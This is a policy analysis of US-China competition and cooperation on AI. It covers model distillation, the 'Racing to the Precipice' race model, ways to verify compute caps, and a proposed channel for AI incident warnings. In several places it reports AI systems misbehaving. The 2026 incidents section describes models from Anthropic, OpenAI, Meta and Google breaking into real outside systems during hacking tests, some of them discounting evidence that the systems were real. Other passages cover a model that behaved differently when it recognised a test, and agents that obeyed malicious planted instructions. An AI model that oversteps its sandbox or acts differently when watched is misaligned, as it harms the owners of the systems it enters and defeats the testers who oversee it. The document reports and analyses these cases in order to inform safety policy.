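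The published figures can't show how much of China's progress came from copying. If exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

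The dispute is already making it harder for the two sides to examine each other's models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they operate. American developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, partly to prevent copying, although outside researchers would like to use that reasoning to check for dangerous behaviour.

### Limits on open-weight models

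In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the most capable ones.

The American case for restricting Chinese models is about security. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. That is a good reason to keep such a model out of a bank's systems, but a weaker one for a general ban, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, add safeguards and test the result. In China, a general ban would look like an attempt to protect American companies that charge for their models, a motive Xiao Qian already attributes to Anthropic.

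Chinese officials have not publicly explained the possible curbs on foreign access. They may want to keep valuable technology from competitors or dangerous tools from criminals. The curbs would be hard to reconcile with Xi's message in Shanghai that month, when he presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and criticised countries that put their own security above that of others. Americans who distrust Beijing would probably say that it had favoured openness only until its models caught up.

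Yet the restriction would also achieve much of what American safety officials want, because the surest safeguard against a dangerous open-weight model is not to release it. If Beijing held back a model that was good at hacking, the world would be safer whatever Beijing's motive. But without an explanation, Washington might suspect that China was keeping a cyberweapon for itself. A short public statement of which dangerous abilities led to the decision would reduce that suspicion.

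### A model of the race

Competition can also make each side take more risks with its own AI systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes this problem with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

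A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, and nothing after a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, *μ*, is high, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

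Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 2, enmity is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 0.05. But it also accepts a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same 0.05. The team gains nothing overall, so both teams stay completely safe.

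Now suppose both teams know that one has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.1, and the trailing team can win by choosing just under 0.1. That gives the trailing team almost a 10% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.4, so that the trailing team can't overtake it without abandoning all precautions and making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

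A leader that knows its rival is close behind can't afford to be careful. If the gap were 1 or more, it could be completely safe and still win, which is one argument for keeping a large lead. Averaged over all possible gaps, though, knowing each other's capabilities makes disaster more likely. The formulas give these risks for *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level, up to 1 | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Risk with two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Risk with five teams, *e* = 1 |
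|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | *μ* ÷ (*e* × number of teams) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | Own capability ÷ (*e* × number of rivals + 1) | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | Lead over second place ÷ *e* | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The comparisons between these percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the right value of *μ* or *e* for the real race. Halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Diplomacy is therefore useful even without a treaty, provided it makes each side mind the other's success less. Adding competitors raises the risk considerably. The US and China each have several companies at or near the frontier, so an agreement between the two governments that fails to bind those companies leaves most of the race in place.

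### What rivals should tell each other

The dangerous information in the model is about capability, so the model does not imply that the two governments should keep everything secret. Teams in the model cannot show that they are taking precautions, or agree that each will take them if the other does. Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements could let teams escape the equilibrium, and note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

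Bessent wants to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Transparency is safer on some subjects than on others. Governments can share testing methods and warnings about accidents without revealing much about who is ahead. They can also share results for publicly available models, which anyone can test. Results for unreleased models are riskier to share. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's private model could complete a long network attack unaided, it would give a useful safety warning but also reveal how far China had to catch up. Such disclosures would be wiser as part of an agreement that also limits what each side does next.

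Even in the model, when enmity and *μ* are low, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, for example, the risk is 42% instead of 56%. The risk is lower still if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, but companies that publish test scores every few weeks cannot return to that state.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that safety slows development. A reader in a LessWrong discussion on the *ai arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety to make a product work. For example, an AI agent that deletes its customers' databases is unsafe and hard to sell. Teams have no reason to skimp on precautions against such failures, and knowing about a rival does no harm. The model fits other precautions better, such as waiting before using a new AI system to build the next one.

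The model also has a single finish line and one winner. In reality, the best American and Chinese public models are about three months apart, and the trailing side has kept closing the gap without the race ending. If second place is nearly as good as first, a close rival is a weaker reason to take risks. Teams in the model also can't learn from a rival's work, whereas real developers can use distillation to benefit from the leader's progress. But beliefs matter more than any of these facts. If leaders in Washington and Beijing think the first very powerful AI will decide everything, they will behave like the teams in the model even if they are wrong.

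### Attempts to keep safety talks separate

American officials have long hoped to protect cooperation on shared dangers from the rest of the relationship. In September 2021 Wang Yi told John Kerry, the US climate envoy, that this would not work, because if climate cooperation was an oasis surrounded by desert, the desert would sooner or later swallow it.

After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States, along with cooperation on drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants. Kerry complained that this punished the world, not the United States. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali that November.

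American and Chinese officials held one session of nuclear arms control talks, in Washington in November 2023, their first in almost five years. In July 2024 China said it had suspended discussions about another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi could make this agreement while his officials were refusing to negotiate, but it gave experts no chance to question each other about warning systems or new missiles.

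The United States has also made talks depend on China's conduct. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had flown over the United States.

Chip controls have done less visible damage to cooperation than disputes over Taiwan. The Bali meeting that revived the climate talks took place only five weeks after the first controls, and the Woodside summit took place a month after Washington tightened them in 2023. On the day of the Geneva AI talks in May 2024, Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the talks went ahead. Trump and Xi also met on the day the rule on foreign data centres took effect. But export controls may take longer to affect cooperation. No second round followed Geneva, and there is no public record of the AI session due in November 2026. Other causes could explain both, so the evidence shows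 only that chip controls need not stop leaders from meeting.

Stanciuc reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September 2026 talks in New York excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although these are the issue Beijing has most consistently asked to reopen. According to Stan, the controls had not come up at the May summit either. Beijing still went ahead with the AI session, so it was evidently willing to discuss safety without concessions on chips. Before the session, Quartz reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks, and technical questions are the easiest to keep separate from a trade dispute.

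The separation was incomplete, because the AI session was part of the trade consultations and the same officials led both. Washington also bargains over some export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the Commerce Department's rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies until January 10, 2027, when the extended tariff truce also runs out. Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington will trade some controls for economic concessions while declaring others a matter of national security.

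If both deadlines pass without another extension, the AI Dialogue will face a harder test than the chip restrictions of November, because the officials responsible for keeping it going would also be handling the renewed trade war. Moving the AI experts into a separate channel with its own schedule would remove that overlap. It would not protect the channel from a crisis over Taiwan, since Beijing deliberately cut the climate and nuclear channels even though neither concerned trade.

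### What the two publics think

Americans have become more willing to work with China. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about 2,100 adults whether the United States should "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or actively work to limit the growth of its power. Fifty-three percent chose cooperation, up from 40% a year earlier. The question did not mention AI, and someone who wants more trade with China may still oppose sharing anything about frontier models.

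The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 76% thought AI needed international laws and regulation, though they could favour such rules without wanting Washington and Beijing to write them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China.

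The American and Chinese publics differ more about AI itself. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, which probably widened the gap. An American president who proposed joint limits could appeal to existing worries about AI, while Xi would have to explain why China should restrain a technology that most respondents there welcome. However, Xi doesn't face an election, and people in China may hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with official policy.

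None of these surveys measured whether people would accept a downside to cooperation. A voter may support cooperation until it means the other country catches up, and negotiators would learn more from a question that included that tradeoff.

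## Whether AI commitments can be checked without exposing secrets

In the race model, teams take dangerous risks partly because none of them can show the others that it is being careful. Governments have the same problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that a country may refuse to regulate its companies unless it can see that its rivals are regulating theirs. But American and Chinese data centres hold model designs, customers' files and perhaps military work, which neither government wants the other to see. An ideal check would reveal only whether a country had kept its promise.

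*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements governments could verify immediately and which would need years of preparation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper admits that the political will for this does not exist, but it shows in detail what strict checking would involve.

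*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that checking commitments would matter less if the United States could keep its lead through export controls and very strong security around models, but that lead is already short.

### What a checker would have to observe

Suppose both countries capped the compute used to train any one model. The draft treaty sets the cap at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that. To check compliance, each country would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and how much of their work is training. It would also have to rule out undeclared chips and large training runs disguised as several small ones.

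A promise to test models before release requires different evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a promise that developers will deploy powerful models widely only after an evaluation of the risks. The checker would have to confirm that the tests took place, that the testers tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities, and that the company released the same model it tested. Even an honest test can mislead. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being in a test so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its real aims.

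A delay before a model helps to build its successor, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, is the hardest of the three to observe. The checker would have to know when the new model was ready, because the wait starts then, and what employees used it for until the wait ended. Chips may be equally busy whether a model is repairing billing software or designing a new training method. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to find out whether someone is training a new model than whether they are using an existing one for dangerous research.

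### Registers, satellites and inspectors

A chip register is the starting point for a compute cap. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022. The list would include the location of each cluster and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training would start under the treaty, and about two years to reach the cap.

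The United States and China have no joint register of AI chips. Registering new chips is easier than finding old ones, because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. But China's chip industry is growing, and Washington cannot use Nvidia's sales records to track Huawei's output. Even for American chips, published estimates of how many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn were hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

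In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested allowing only countries with certified AI regulation to import advanced chips, as an incentive to take part. This incentive would have been stronger for China in 2024 than it is now, when Chinese customs officers are turning away H200 chips.

The draft treaty would also confine large clusters to declared data centres that inspectors can reach. Existing large centres could keep their locations and owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI centres away from military equipment now, so that foreign inspectors can visit them later.

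An attacker could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. Scher and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, because other countries could disable concentrated chips if their owner broke the proposed treaty. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise cyberattacks and military strikes. Chinese or American generals would probably see this vulnerability as a reason to keep some chips off the list. Countries might therefore declare their chips more honestly under a treaty with milder penalties.

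Satellite images and power data can reveal large data centres without their owners' help. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. A data centre of that size also needs substations and power lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find one. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Because these methods observe data centres only from outside, they expose few secrets but cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

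Inspectors can count chips that a satellite cannot see. For suspicious sites, the draft treaty provides challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours of a decision and at most 20 inspections per country each year. But the decision requires consensus on an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. That rule would not help a council of two, so a US-China agreement would need an automatic right to a few inspections a year.

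Arms control inspectors have sometimes worked without seeing inside a building. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh and scan large vehicles on the way out, but could not enter the plants. Inspectors could stay outside, which protected secrets, because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed. Gate checks would not reliably catch a trained model, which can be sent out over a network.

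The draft treaty would require developers to show all their training code and data to the treaty's staff before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information, but they accept this because they think the alternative is a risk of human extinction. Governments that think the danger is smaller are unlikely to accept such a leak.

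### Proof of what a chip has computed

Harack and colleagues want to check computations without showing them to the other side. Their method starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string and check whether it matches the original. As a data centre ran, its equipment would produce these strings for the code, data and models in use. The company would hand over the strings and keep the files.

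The company would later encrypt the files and send them to a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the earlier strings and then check whether the work had followed the rules. The checking country could add its own secret tests, so that the company could not prepare for them. Only the results would leave the building, such as whether a training run had stayed under the cap.

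The same method could help check a promise to test a model before release. A company would commit to its model before the tests began, and the released model would have to match. Anyone could check this for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model see only its answers, so trusted equipment would have to confirm which model was producing them.

The strings could come from the AI chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets people run a computation on private data while revealing only the result. But this feature was mainly a product for cloud customers, and researchers still need to find out how well it resists a government that has physical possession of the chip and years to attack it.

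The alternative is new monitoring hardware in the network between the chips. These devices would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could inspect them closely or even make them together. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months, though they leave open the cost and timeline of a large system.

Adding new checking features to AI chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for development, and companies would then have to make new chips or modify old ones. The chips would also be hard to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing backdoors, so it would be unlikely to welcome chips with an official monitoring function.

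Belfield describes a simpler proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the chip's work, so it cannot tell from a late answer whether that work was forbidden.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot verify rules about data centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armies will use the same kinds of systems for secret work. But the five years are an estimate for a system that nobody has built. Harack still wrote in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that new tools "could" make AI governance credible without exposing secrets.

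### What employees could report

A few engineers usually know about a secret project, and any of them might reveal it. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against people who report violations, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. Such people may be the best source of evidence on whether a promised delay is being kept, because they know what they asked the model to do.

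Protecting whistleblowers would be hard. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about a hidden data centre would risk prosecution for leaking state secrets, and an American who informed Beijing would face a similar risk. Asylum would help only those able to leave the country. The treaty also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, but it allows the researcher's own government to supervise the interview, which would discourage frank answers.

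Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on people to be quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. They are more useful in combination with other methods. If satellites, chip records and employees each have an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will reveal it. The chance would be lower if a well-hidden project could evade all three for the same reason.

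| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declared chips and their locations | Possible targets | Sales records exist, but no joint US-China register |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Very little | Intelligence agencies can use it now |
| Inspections | Number and type of chips | Equipment, security systems and perhaps code | Familiar from arms control, but no US-China agreement for AI |
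| Confidential computing | Whether a computation followed a rule | Only the result, if the chip is secure | Available on some chips, unproven against governments |
| Network monitoring and a neutral data centre | Whether a computation followed a rule | Only the result, if the whole system is secure | Research |
| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Whatever the person knows | Some domestic protection, but no US-China scheme |

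The methods ready today for checking AI commitments either reveal too little about a company's computations or expose too much about the company. Most methods that could avoid both problems are still being researched.

### How soon a check must catch a cheat

Even an imperfect check can change a government's decision. In the version of the restraint game where a country gets 5 for racing alone, even complete trust could not make restraint the better choice. Suppose a check has a chance *q* of exposing a cheat in time for the other country to start racing too, in which case both get 2.

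If its rival shows restraint, a country gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same. If it cheats, its average payoff is 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught. Restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*q*, or *q* ≥ 1/3. A check that misses most cheating could therefore still deter it.

The result changes if the check is slow. Suppose the cheating country has gained most of its advantage by the time its rival finds out, and keeps 4.5. The expected value of cheating is then 4.5*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 0.5*q*. Even a country certain to be found out would get 4.5, more than the 4 it gets from restraint.

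| What a country keeps after its rival catches it | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Certainty |
| 4.5 | No chance is high enough |

Inspecting soon after a suspicion arises therefore matters as much as monitoring many sites. A government with money to improve only one of these may do better to speed up inspections.

The threshold of 1/3 assumes that the country is sure its rival will show restraint. Suppose instead that it puts the chance of that at *p*. If the rival cheats, a timely check raises the restraining country's payoff from 0 to 2. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least 2(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *q*). If the check catches half of all cheats in time, *p* must be at least 2/3. If it catches 80%, *p* need only be about 22%. Good checks can therefore replace much of the trust that the two countries lack, but with a check that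 barely passes the 1/3 threshold, each country must still be almost certain that the other will show restraint.

False alarms raise the minimum value of *q*. If an honest country has a 10% chance of facing a mistaken accusation that starts a race, restraint is worth only 3.8, and *q* must be at least 0.4. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* analyzes how to handle ambiguous findings. Governments would need a quick way to resolve them before either reacted.

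How quickly a check must work depends on what was promised. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the training cap in about 12 days, and one of 10,000 in little more than a day. A register that governments update every 90 days would catch neither in time. But exceeding the cap would not by itself put a country ahead in AI. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than any developer had carried out when Belfield wrote in 2024, would occupy the 10,000 chips for almost four months, giving intelligence agencies a reasonable chance to find the site.

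The release of an open-weight model is detected immediately, but nobody can recall the copies, so the check has to come before the release. A company that ignores a 14-day delay will probably not be noticed until the violation is over. But it gains only two weeks, so it has less reason to cheat and a slow check does less harm.

### Why a compute cap weakens

A cap on compute limits the number of operations used to train a model, not what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly. But operations are easy to define and count, while nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

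Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year, three times the cap, would fit under it next year, and one that takes nine times the cap would fit the year after.

The monitoring thresholds also become less protective. After a little more than four years at this rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would not monitor, could produce a model that would take 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the same protection, governments would also have to cut the maximum size of unmonitored clusters by two-thirds every year. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about one after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to check home computers.

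Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain also predates the current use of AI models in AI research, so the rate may now be higher. Some recent gains come from running a finished model longer on each question, which a cap on training does not limit.

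Under the draft treaty, technical staff could lower the cap, immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Governments would also ban research that made general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think the treaty would fail without it. They argue that it is enforceable because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential.

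Limits on algorithmic research would be far harder to check than limits on chips. An algorithm may begin as a few lines of code or a conversation, and AI models can now do some of the work. To learn whether a company had found a better training method, inspectors would have to examine what it most wants to hide. A cap on compute is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, with a fixed date on which both governments must lower it, replace it or let it end. Keeping it for decades would require controls on research too.

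### Safety research that rivals can share

The two countries could jointly develop ways to check commitments before they agree on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks of joint research. Such research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

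By these standards, research on verification is one of the safer subjects. A method for proving how much compute a training run used does not help anyone build a better model. The work could still reveal weaknesses in chips or data centres, and a dishonest partner might plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

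Written protocols, such as common procedures for assessing risks, also expose relatively few secrets, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The danger is more commercial, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

Sharing computers and software is riskier, because most tools for safety research can also help to develop stronger models. Tests of dangerous abilities raise a similar problem, because testers look for ways to improve a model's performance to find out what it can do at its best, and the other side can use these methods too. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Tests of hacking ability may also reveal what a government knows about weaknesses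 in its own networks, while tests for false or biased answers reveal much less.

Some of the best practices for testing that Scott Bessent hopes the two countries will exchange are therefore safer to share than others. An American official would give little away by explaining how long testers should have with a model and who should see the results. Handing over the hacking tests themselves would be riskier.

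Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by argument and did not measure how much useful knowledge leaks from joint projects. They also did not compare the benefits of the four subjects, so the safest one to share may not be the most valuable. Still, cooperation is already common outside government. Since 2017, American researchers on AI safety have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, though they write most of their papers without foreign partners.

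Scientists and company researchers from 13 countries reached similar conclusions in Singapore in May 2026, a year after the meeting there that produced a shared glossary. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They listed risk thresholds, incident reports, standards for identifying AI agents, and hardware that can prove a country is keeping a commitment among the subjects on which competitors could gain from working together. The Singapore group drew on the work of Bucknall and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

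The group was less confident about what happens inside companies. It found that researchers still lack even basic measures of how far developers have automated AI research, and thought this could hinder international agreements. Without such measures, two governments that agreed on a delay before a model builds its successor could not define exactly which work the delay covered.

### Chan's proposal to share a little at first

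China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing" at a discussion in Washington on October 6, 2026. As a first step, much smaller than a treaty, the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating what each must disclose. They would gradually share more. Before the May summit, Chan had also suggested official channels and non-binding safety guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

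At the same event, Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges that would improve safety without binding either country. He suggested discussing how to assess the risk of losing control of a model and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how developers could build test environments that models cannot escape. American companies have an obvious interest in the answer after the escapes of 2026, and sharing it would give China little help in building a stronger model.

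*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) likewise recommends a modest exchange of best practices without negotiations. It advises keeping export controls and open-source policy off the agenda and sending technical experts along with senior officials, because the 2024 Geneva talks suffered from not having both.

None of these exchanges would show whether a company was obeying a cap, and participants could choose to share only what made their country look good. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable model at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need.

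The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion from a distance. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured one explosion there. The treaty came into force in December 1990. Washington and Beijing could try something comparable by testing their monitoring equipment on a small training run that uses public code and data, so that neither side would risk exposing secrets.

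## How a US-China channel for AI incidents could work

The planned incident channel needs an office in each country, a connection between them and agreement on when to use it. It can work without the verification tools that researchers are still developing. The channel is also the closest the two governments have come to putting shared responsibility into practice, because a government that sent a warning would be telling its rival about a danger that began in its own country.

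### What the governments have left open

According to EconoTimes, Bessent describes a channel in which each government would be responsible for warning the other about its own country's models. No public text explains which incidents are serious enough to warrant a warning, who would staff the channel, how fast a warning must come, what it should contain or what the receiving government should do with it.

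Christopher LaRoche discussed this gap in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. According to EconoTimes, he cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China have not agreed on what would justify a warning or how the recipient should react, so either could misread a technical event as an attack.

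In its October 2 commentary, Yuyuan Tantian named three tasks for the November talks. The first is for the governments to agree on how to classify AI risks, including which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. The second is to settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. The third is to make AI part of wider exchanges between the two countries and let more countries be heard.

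The commentary gives a good reason for the second task: without notices, there are no cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The third task could interfere with the second, because a channel that is also used for wider disputes is easier to cut off when those disputes get worse.

### Models that left their tests in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and other companies' models also entered outside systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.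 CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

In one case, OpenAI said that a model had entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The episode was embarrassing but not dangerous because Australia is an American ally. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's computers in the same way, it would look like espionage.

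Governments learned of some of these events late, and even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing could not have carried information about them before then. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that some breaches became known only months afterwards, and some only because the companies reported themselves.

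### Which incidents deserve a warning

The American proposal in September covered incidents that amount to national security events. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, had already suggested a fuller definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would count an event if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangered life or property and required an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. A policy outline called *Incident reporting* sets numerical thresholds instead. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

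The numbers are easy to apply, but the financial threshold is low, since a ransomware attack on a hospital can cost much more than $200,000. An office that received notices of incidents that small every day might overlook an important one. All these definitions except perhaps the American one also measure harm, and the intrusion into the Australian statistics service apparently caused almost none. A similar incident in Beijing would need an explanation precisely because the damage was small and the motive unclear.

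The International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks, handle a similar problem with four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the answer to at least two is yes. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

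In an AI version, governments could consider whether the incident might cause serious harm, whether it is still going on, whether it has crossed the border, and whether the other government could mistake it for a deliberate act. A test model found inside a Chinese ministry's network would meet the last two conditions even if it had damaged nothing. The list of events that governments must always report could start with a developer being unable to shut down its model and the theft of a frontier model's parameters.

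### What older warning systems offer

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger to collect their urgent cables, according to Lawfare. The hotline that opened in August 1963 used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text is harder to mistranslate and gives the reader time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the Egyptian coast were investigating an attack on an American ship, the *Liberty*. The Soviet Union might have seen the aircraft anyway, but the message explained their purpose. An AI warning would often do the same for activity that the other country might detect on its own.

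The 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers was for more routine business. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices about missile launches and treaty matters around the clock, using prepared forms. Al-Sayed thinks that writing such forms for AI would itself be useful, because governments would have to think through the technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. That message was an accusation, which suggests that a channel meant for clearing up accidents can easily take on other uses.

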